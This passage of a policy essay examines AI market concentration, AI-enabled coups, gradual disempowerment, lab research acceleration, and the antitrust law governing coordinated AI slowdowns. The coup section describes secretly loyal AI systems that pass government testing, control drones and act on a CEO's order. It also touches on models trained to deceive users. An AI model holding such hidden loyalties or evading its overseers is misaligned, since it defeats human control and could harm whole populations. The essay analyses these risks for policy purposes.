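Large companies also have legal duties that small ones don't have. California's frontier AI law puts its heaviest requirements on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic had to publish its finances before it could sell shares to the public, so outsiders know how much it spends on computing. Neither requirement depends on how many rivals a company has, so regulators could get the same information from each large lab whether there were two or ten.

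The reply is weakest where the public depends on the company. Closing one restaurant is easy because people can eat somewhere else. If a judge ordered the only company behind a country's hospital and banking software to switch off its model, the order would immediately hurt patients and customers, and the judge would know that before signing it. The four nonprofits want an order to stop training new models, which would avoid much of this problem because existing chatbots could keep running.

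## From market power to political control

Rulers depend on other people to collect taxes, run ministries, and serve as soldiers and police, and they soon lose power if enough of those people refuse to obey. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could end this dependence, so that whoever controls the AI could control a country indefinitely. Their argument is a good reason to worry about any small group with much better AI than everyone else, and it applies to governments at least as much as to companies. Having a large share of chatbot users would add little to the danger.

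### The argument

Korinek and Vipra compare the roughly $3 billion that buyers spent on generative AI in 2023 with a world economy of $100 trillion. But several labs want to build AI that can do any mental work a person can do. If they succeed, the two economists write, the market for foundation models "would be the entire economy", and the few firms dominating it would probably have more power than any company has had before. Korinek and Vipra call this scenario speculative. They also mention the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that generative AI will add only 0.07% a year to growth over a decade, in which case it would matter little who dominates the market. It is still unclear which is closer to the truth, though Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was already more than five times the whole market of 2023.

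A company can be enormously rich without running a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain how control of AI could turn into political control. Their argument needs four premises:

1. AI becomes better than the top human experts at the work involved in taking and holding power, such as weapons design, hacking, strategy and administration.
2. Governments, armies and AI labs replace many of their people with it.
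3. A few people decide whom the AI obeys.
4. Nobody else has the AI, the weapons or the legal power to stop those people in time.

If all four are true, a small group could seize a country without winning many supporters. It could also stay in power, because its AI workforce would never retire or change sides, and the group's leader could replace even close allies with machines. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove in the same category as human extinction, since people couldn't learn from the mistake and try again.

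### Why it matters how many people can refuse

In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The third official in line carried out the order, but the resignations caused an uproar, and Nixon was out of office within a year. Davidson and colleagues count refusals like these, along with whistleblowing and soldiers' reluctance to join coups, among the main limits on people in power.

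AI could weaken this limit long before it replaced everyone. Suppose each person whose help a plot needs has a 10% chance of refusing and exposing it. If the plot needs 100 people, the chance that none of them does so is about 1 in 38,000. With 20 people it is 12%, and with five it is 59%. (Real people influence one another, so refusals would come in clusters, but the chance would still rise steeply as the number fell.)

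The AI would also have to obey the plotters. Davidson and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. First, an institution's leader could openly demand loyal AI. In one of their scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Some of the robots then follow an illegal order. Second, an AI system could be secretly loyal to someone else while seeming to serve its owner.

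Neither is possible at scale today. AI can do a lot of office work, but an army also needs physical work done. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and could cost less than $1 once factories make enough of them. They accept that robots need much more development before they can match people at every task. Armies also have good reasons to be careful with weapons that fire without a human decision. But a government doesn't need robots to watch its opponents, censor them and run its ministries without dissent. The premise that AI could replace people is therefore much more plausible for officials and intelligence analysts than for infantry.

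### Could a company do it?

No AI company has an army, a police force or courts. By suspending Claude Fable 5, the US government showed that it can stop a leading lab.

Davidson and colleagues' answer is that a company might get its AI into the army by selling it. Their scenario runs roughly like this:

1. A lab replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer to the chief executive.
2. The chief executive tells those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next model.
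3. That model helps to design its successors and passes the loyalty on.
4. The government tests the successors, finds nothing wrong and puts them in charge of drones and communications.
5. The systems act together when the chief executive gives the order.

Controlling part of the armed forces might be enough, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

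This plan could fail at several points. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025, researchers could train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and the training took a lot of technical work that coworkers would notice. An army could also buy from several labs, so that one lab's hidden loyalty reached only some of its weapons. Market concentration removes these protections. If one lab were far ahead, the army would have no equally good alternative, and no outsider would have the expertise to check the lab's models.

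A company might also gain control without breaking any law. Davidson and colleagues mention that an AI monopolist might outgrow the state, but don't say how likely this is. Suppose a company produces 5% of a country's output and grows by 50% a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. It would produce half of the country's output after about eight years and 90% after about fourteen. By then it could pay for nearly anything, including most of what governments do.

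The weakness of this argument is that everyone could see a company moving towards political control years in advance, and a parliament can tax it, split it up or nationalise it. It is less certain that a parliament would do so, because a government that got half its tax revenue from one company would be very reluctant to harm it.

### Could a government do it?

A head of state would need fewer steps than a company to seize power with AI. The army already takes the president's orders, so the president could insist that its software obey, without hiding anything in it. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, describes three routes to power. Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on the office. Only the private force mainly concerns companies,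 and it is probably the hardest route because someone would notice the weapons being manufactured.

Elected leaders in many countries have dismantled checks on their own power, but it is hard to think of a modern company that has taken over a rich democracy. A government is therefore more likely than a company to misuse AI to gain political control, though the two working together might be the most dangerous case.

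How many labs a country should have is a difficult question. A president who wanted obedient AI would find one lab easier to pressure than five, but having five labs doesn't protect anyone if the president needs only one of them to agree. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, whatever its merits, shows that one lab's refusal, in this case Anthropic's, may achieve little when the government can ask another. If the country had only one lab, its refusal would deprive the government of the technology, at least until the government took over the lab.

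Davidson and colleagues think the risk of a coup is serious when there are several similar labs and significantly higher when there is only one. They advise governments not to centralise AI development unless other dangers make it necessary. Someone who thinks racing between labs is the bigger danger could accept all of this and still favour merging them.

### How long a lead lasts

To overpower everyone else, a group needs much better AI than they have, and so far no group has kept such a lead for long. Davidson and colleagues note that about four groups trained the most expensive models before 2020 and more than twenty have done so since.

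They expect this to change when AI can do AI research by itself. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would then produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in four months. In that case, a lab that automated its research four months before its rivals would have a lead like the one ChatGPT had over GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic. It could use that lead to buy more chips, lobby for rules against its competitors or sabotage them.

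That estimate is a forecast of a situation nobody has seen. The best measurements of what is happening now are the ones METR used to estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace since October 2025, though other reasonable calculations gave quite different results.

| Calculation | Progress compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its version of Epoch AI's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
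| The same models under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models together | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, and 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the figures for the other analysis choices and for all developers, along with two explanations METR offered for the lower result when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic may also really have sped up more than its rivals, which would be the worrying explanation here.

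Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing hadn't caused it. Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, staff guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if that guess was right, the company as a whole was moving only about twice as fast, so something other than individual researchers' speed was holding it back.

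OpenAI appears to have sped up less. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. But the agents succeeded only a quarter of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. An article on the Russian site ixbt.com, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that the researchers mostly credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. It says OpenAI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That would be a speed-up of about 17%, although the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index.

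A difference like this between two labs would matter a great deal if it lasted. Suppose the leader starts four months ahead, measured in progress at the old pace, and then moves at twice that pace for a year.

| Follower's pace | Leader's advantage after a year |
|---|---|
| Also 2 times | 4 months of progress |
| 1.2 times | About 14 months |
| Unchanged | 16 months |

The leading lab's advantage grows uncontrollably only if better AI speeds up its research and its followers can't get AI as good. If the leader and followers speed up equally, the advantage doesn't grow.

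Followers could get the same research speedup if the leader released its models, which is why unreleased models matter so much. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that, judging only by Anthropic's public models, its progress could seem to have hardly sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear once the internal models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, whose training ended between July and October 2026. For some months, Anthropic's staff were working with AI that its rivals could neither buy nor copy. The rivals had unreleased models too, and nobody outside the companies can compare them.

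A shortage of chips might stop any one lab from pulling far ahead. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that computing power could become a more important limit as AI removes the others, because new ideas still need experiments. In OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff, the median answer was to give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to keep their AI agents for three months, so they evidently found computing power harder to spare than colleagues. If experiments are the limit, a lab with excellent AI researchers but few chips won't pull far ahead of a rival with more chips. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

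The 2026 evidence therefore makes it more plausible that AI will greatly speed up research, but it provides much less evidence about whether one lab will get far ahead of the others. A speed-up of about 2 is also still far below Davidson's scenario, in which progress runs nine times as fast.

### Losing control without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which people lose political control without anyone seizing power. It argues that states treat their citizens fairly well partly because they need them. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to educate its workers and keep them healthy, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to give them rights. If AI did most of the work, taxes would come from AI profits and machines would replace soldiers. People might still vote, but the government would lose little by ignoring them.

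A real example is the rentier state, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its taxpayers. Its government can often buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and neglect everyone else.

The comparison doesn't prove that democracies would decay. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a country that doesn't. No such country has ever existed, so there is little more evidence either way.

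They also reject the obvious remedy of having the state tax AI companies and share out the money. This would keep people fed but leave them dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios tend to assume uninterrupted AI progress. This is a fair point because a long pause would give voters and courts time to adapt. Since the speed-up at Anthropic, though, the assumption looks less reckless than it did.

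In this scenario, the main cause is competition rather than market concentration. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and countries that keep people in charge of their armies fear falling behind countries that hand the decisions to AI. A hundred small AI firms could produce this result as easily as one giant, and perhaps sooner. A giant could also lobby against attempts to slow the process, but breaking up the company wouldn't stop it.

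### Which kind of concentration matters

People often say one company is "dominating AI" without specifying whether it has most of the chatbot users, keeps the strongest models for its own staff, or controls the computing power.

| A firm dominates | What this lets it do | What it may still lack | Nearest case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | Influence what a great many people read | Better AI than its rivals | OpenAI, whose best released model was about level with Anthropic's |
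| The strongest internal models | Pull ahead in research, hacking or weapons design | Enough chips to use them widely | Anthropic in April 2026, when it kept Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
| Computing | Decide which labs can grow | A leading model | Amazon, which supplies Anthropic and whose Ergo model trails Claude |

OpenAI has the largest share of chatbot users, but it rents much of its computing from other companies and has close rivals in research. Anthropic had about a tenth of chatbot users in May 2026, yet the fastest progress that anyone outside a lab has measured came from its unreleased models. A government laboratory could have the strongest AI without offering a chatbot.

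The coup argument depends on sole access to the strongest models and on enough computing power to run them. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ calculations a second available by 2030. If an AI worker as capable as a person needed 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the middle of the range they give for the human brain, the company could run 100 million of them at once. A lab with the same model and a thousandth of the chips could run 100,000, which might be enough for a hacking campaign but would not be enough to replace a civil service.

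A large share of the chatbot market matters mostly for persuasion. If AI became extremely good at changing people's minds, a company that talked to a billion people every week would have an obvious way to use that ability. Davidson and colleagues mention this route but leave it out of their analysis, without judging how likely it is. If a chatbot campaigned for its owner, journalists, rivals and many suspicious users would see it too, so the company would probably find this harder to hide than a secret loyalty in a military system.

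None of this appears in the HHI, which treats each firm as a single decision-maker. Davidson and colleagues worry just as much about concentration of power inside a lab. Many employees can now use the newest models, and some can quit and warn the public, as people from Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. A lab that automated its research would need far fewer employees. Executives could also limit access to the strongest models for plausible security reasons and exempt themselves. If four labs of equal size were each run by one person and a very large number of AI systems, the HHI would be only 2,500, even though four people would control the most powerful technology in the world.

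## Competition law, safety agreements and other remedies

Under competition law, rival companies are supposed to decide separately what to make, what to charge and when to launch. A lab that wants to end a race needs its rivals to slow down too, so it has a reason to agree with them on those decisions. In September 2026 the leaders of four American AI developers said publicly that development should slow, and within a week some of their customers had sued them for it.

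### From Amodei's essay to the White House

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI releases (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In a statement signed in July, senior employees of several leading labs admitted to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, count more than 1,300 signatories to an open letter that seems to be the same statement.

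On 12 September Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors, and progress had sped up drastically. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He didn't want to stop training. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. He proposed three steps:

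1. Each lab gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that the company has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from the company it evaluates has a strong reason to soften its criticism.

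The second step is the one that conflicts with competition law, and Amodei acknowledged that some of it would be "legally challenging". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that he asked for an antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss joint limits, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all paying subscribers, claiming that an agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their main difficulty is probably proving that an agreement exists. Praising a rival's essay is suggestive, but nobody has published a limit, a date or a penalty that the four companies accepted. OpenAI could also have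 decided alone to pause in September.

On 29 September Donald Trump unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Amodei and Musk signed it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended without signing, Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The companies promised four layers of control:

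- systems that monitor what models can do and whether they follow their developers' intentions
- an internal team that checks whether those systems work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new legal requirements. Gan estimates that it would not slow the race because it has no penalties and does not limit the pace of AI development. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, which gives lawyers another set of meetings between competitors to worry about under antitrust law. By early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to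 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

### A limit on how well models predict text

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that labs would promise not to cross until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (Bloomberg, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). Altman and Brockman expanded on this on 30 November, calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they complained that OpenAI had to make such decisions, including its September pause, without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable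 standards.

OpenAI has proposed limits on superintelligence, but it still wants many companies to succeed, partly because competition keeps power from concentrating in one organisation, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Diario TI pointed out in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

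Amodei's second essay proposes legal limits on AI development. Public agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block their training or release. A lab would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. If a lab went through four such models in 18 months, the waiting would add at most 8 to 12 months, and less if it kept working with older models in the meantime. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, stresses that Amodei presents his principles as a minimum and that Amodei opposes broad federal pre-emption of state laws. This position is much tougher than the draft bill that leaked from Anthropic.

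OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

A model that always gives the right piece of text a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. The score depends on how the developer cuts up the text. Suppose one model splits a word into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/4, while another treats the whole word as one piece and gives it 1/16. The two models predict the word equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second 16. Outsiders can adjust for this only if they know how each lab cuts up its text.

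Perplexity also measures only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's own figures, pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all progress in that time came from later stages such as reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit set just above GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of the advances that made models more useful and dangerous over the next three years. However, OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside perplexity, and pre-training has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

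Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common way to measure capability, according to Diario TI. But OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them, and Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between labs. Still, OpenAI has promised to keep publishing a commercially sensitive number that its rivals can use to track its progress.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

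Critics on the left and the right suspect that the leading labs want rules because rules would keep out competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites the writer Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for the warning that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their rents, the extra profits they make because they face too little competition. Doctorow has spent years attacking Big Tech's monopolies, while Horowitz's firm invests in startups and funds campaigns for light regulation of AI.

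In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. Amodei lent this criticism some support by writing that coordinated pacing would give leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

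The suspicion that safety rules protect large labs from smaller competitors is more justified for some rules than for others. If audits and paperwork cost every lab $50 million a year, Anthropic, at its pace in the first half of 2026, would take in that much revenue in less than a day. A startup with $200 million of revenue would spend a quarter of it. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California did in its frontier AI law, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company proposed an early version of that exemption. But developers with little revenue can also build dangerous models.

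Unlike licensing and compliance rules, a cap on capability stops the leading companies first. If followers are six months behind and the leaders have to stop for a year, the followers reach the cap halfway through, and the leaders' prices should then fall. A leader that only wanted to protect its profits would do better to ask for expensive audits or a ban on training with its models' answers. So the objection that safety rules protect the leaders is fairly strong against licensing and compliance rules but much weaker against a cap, at least if the cap puts no requirements on models far below it.

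### What American law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) explains that courts usually treat fixing prices, dividing up customers and restricting output as illegal *per se*, condemning them without considering the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

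A joint pause looks very much like a restriction of output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop and sell certain products. The legal risk depends on the pause's design. Felstead compares four versions from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's 2023 proposal for pausing whenever a model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

| Design | Antitrust risk | Commits rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | No |
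| Labs sign a contract to pause together | High, and possibly illegal per se | Yes |
| Each lab signs up with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain, but easier to defend | Yes |
| A law requires the pause | None for obeying it | Yes, within that country |

Felstead points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a pause holds only if the labs promise to join it, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating. Those same features would help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

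Safety might not work as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI labs because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't customers. But the engineers also argued that the public was at risk, so the two cases differ mainly in the scale of the possible harm.

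The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research ventures some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government in advance can limit any award to the actual damage instead of triple. If 10 million subscribers each lost $2 of value a month for a year, the award would be $240 million with notification and $720 million without it. The act probably covers labs that design safety tests together. It excludes agreements that restrict what the members market or provide, so it probably doesn't cover an agreement to pause.

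Even $720 million is about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026. Damages paid to chatbot subscribers alone seem unlikely to decide whether a lab tries to prevent a catastrophe, though years of litigation might. Business customers could claim far more, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal cases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also lists directors' duties to their shareholders among the risks, which matters more now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public.

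Felstead's 2025 paper offers several ways out:

- Congress could amend the 1993 act to permit pauses that are transparent, limited in time, open to review and tied to a specific danger.
- It could copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability.
- The Justice Department and the FTC could issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors.
- Labs could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to sue.

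The 2000 federal guidelines on collaboration among competitors would have given little protection to an agreement among AI labs to pause development. They offered joint research projects a safe zone if at least three comparable independent efforts remained outside. With five leading labs, two could have worked together, but an agreement among all five would never have qualified. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked the public in February 2026 what should replace them. They had issued no replacement by July, according to *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral.

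Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Lina Khan, his predecessor, also saw no need for special treatment. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised a meeting to any lab with a concrete concern (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these statements). Most of the antitrust specialists questioned by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance. One of them said that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

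Guidance would not have prevented the September lawsuit, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue whatever the federal agencies think. A law that required pacing would avoid the problem, and American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even a self-serving one. Legislation is therefore the safest route for the labs, but also the one where regulatory capture is most likely. Felstead also mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, under which the president can invite companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence and give them a defence against antitrust claims. Using it would require no new law, but it would let the president decide which labs could talk to one another and about what.

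### What European law allows

Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it allows any that improve production or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict the companies no more than necessary and leave them with real competition. In principle, labs could argue that avoiding a disaster benefits their customers. The last condition would be hard to meet if every leading lab joined the agreement.

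A 2023 regulation automatically exempts joint research by competitors only if they together have no more than 25% of the relevant market, and it generally doesn't cover agreements that limit output or sales. OpenAI alone has more than 25% of chatbot users by Sensor Tower's count.

Irish beef processors, who had too many slaughterhouses for the available cattle, made a comparable agreement that some firms would close and the others would compensate them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that the plan's object was to restrict competition, even though it was meant to rescue an industry in crisis. The processors could still argue for an exception. European law would probably treat an AI pause in much the same way, so it leaves the labs slightly more room than American law but no certainty.

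### Safety agreements and output agreements

As a first test, an agreement is probably legal if each lab stays free to decide what it releases, when and at what price. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and neither gave up any control over its products. Sharing reports of accidents or techniques for preventing them similarly leaves each lab in control. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies took a relaxed view of companies sharing technical warnings about cyberattacks.

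In one of Felstead's contrasting examples, two labs agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can afford safety research. In another, one lab takes business customers and the other takes consumers, to avoid duplicating work. Both agreements would very probably be illegal per se, whatever the labs did with the money, and neither would slow development.

Several real arrangements fall between safety cooperation and collusion. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the antitrust division, said that his staff were monitoring AI companies' collaborations, after reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese firms from copying their models (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). Such work protects both national security and the companies' revenue. Common safety thresholds are also difficult,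 because a lab that helps set the threshold for releasing a kind of model can influence when a rival's model passes it. Sharing planned release dates is riskier still. A lab might need the dates to check that a rival is keeping its word, but members of a cartel would need them for the same reason.

### How the other remedies trade one risk for another

Governments can also act without the labs' agreement. Most of the available measures reduce one danger and increase another.

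| Remedy | Lowers | May raise |
|---|---|---|
| Common limit agreed by labs | Racing | Private control over public questions |
| Splitting a lab in two | Dependence on one company | Racing |
| Separating clouds from labs | Exclusion of rival labs | Pressure on labs to earn money quickly |
| Equal-access duties | Market power | Misuse, if they cover dangerous models |
| Data portability | Careless treatment of captive customers | Racing, perhaps slightly |
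| Licensing | Racing and reckless releases | Capture and political control |
| Liability | Harm to outsiders | Concentration |
| Public computing | Dependence on labs' own experts | Racing, if it pays for frontier models |
| Open weights | Dependence on suppliers, political control | Misuse that nobody can stop |

**Breaking companies up.** If a court split OpenAI into two firms with 23.2% of chatbot users each, the HHI would fall from 3,064 to about 1,990, which US agencies would still call highly concentrated. Both firms would start with copies of the same model, so they would share its faults for at least one model generation. The split would also add a lab to the race, and in Gan's model going from three labs to four raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%.

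Separating layers, for example by making Google sell DeepMind or Amazon sell its shares in Anthropic, would remove a cloud company's reason to favour its own chatbot, but it wouldn't change the number of labs. A sale would also cut DeepMind off from Google's search profits, leaving it as dependent as OpenAI on selling its next model.

Judges are reluctant to force companies to sell parts of their business. On 2 September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange, although the court had found that Google held an illegal monopoly. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), she ordered the company to work with an open bidding standard, let publishers export their data and accept six years of monitoring. The judge in the separate case over Google's search business had already refused to make it sell Chrome.

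**Equal access and portability.** An equal-access duty requires a company that controls a bottleneck to serve rivals on the same terms as its own products, as the European Commission ordered Meta to do on WhatsApp. Applying this duty to phones, messaging apps and cloud computing probably has little effect on safety, because small chatbot companies mostly build on other labs' models and don't compete to develop the most advanced ones.

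A duty to sell to everyone would be a bad idea for the most dangerous models. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argued that the alliance of large firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview risked breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Requiring the sale of Mythos to everyone would have given attackers the same tool. But a lab could also cite security as a reason to keep a profitable model from its competitors, so somebody other than the lab should check the claim.

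Data portability lets people take their chat history, files and saved preferences to another service. In the earlier example of a company with $2 billion in profit, cutting $200 million from testing would lose money if more than 10% of customers left because of it, and portability makes that more likely. Portability helps a hospital less, because switching would also require rebuilding and retesting the software connected to the old model. It could either increase or reduce racing between labs, since a lab that loses customers faster when a rival launches has more reason to hurry, but has less reason to fear coming second if it can win them back just as easily.

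**Licensing.** Under a licensing system, a lab needs official permission to train or release models above some threshold. Of the remedies in this section, only licensing could both slow every lab in a country and let outsiders refuse permission. But large labs would have reason to capture the licensing office, and the staff and money to deal with it. Political control may be a greater danger. A president who can refuse a licence can pressure a lab that won't build what he wants, and in June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could take a model off the market.

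Liability can deter harm without officials having to predict what is dangerous, but it does little to deter a company that couldn't pay the damages. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring every lab to carry insurance, but small labs might then have to close or sell themselves to bigger ones, leaving a safer but more concentrated market.

A government could buy computing power for universities, auditors and safety researchers, who now depend on the companies they study. A budget of $1 billion a year would be about a fortieth of what Anthropic was spending on computing in late 2026. That wouldn't produce a leading model, but it would pay for a lot of testing. A government that spent enough to build leading models would add another lab to the race. If it also shut down the private labs, whoever was in office would directly control the strongest AI.

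Requiring labs to publish their models' weights would do more than any other remedy in the table to stop a few companies, or one government, from controlling access to AI. It would slow a race only if labs also published all their research immediately, which no lab does. Publishing weights also can't be undone, because nobody can recall the copies. It is therefore easiest to defend for models some way behind the frontier, whose abilities are already widely available, and hardest to defend for the next model like Mythos.
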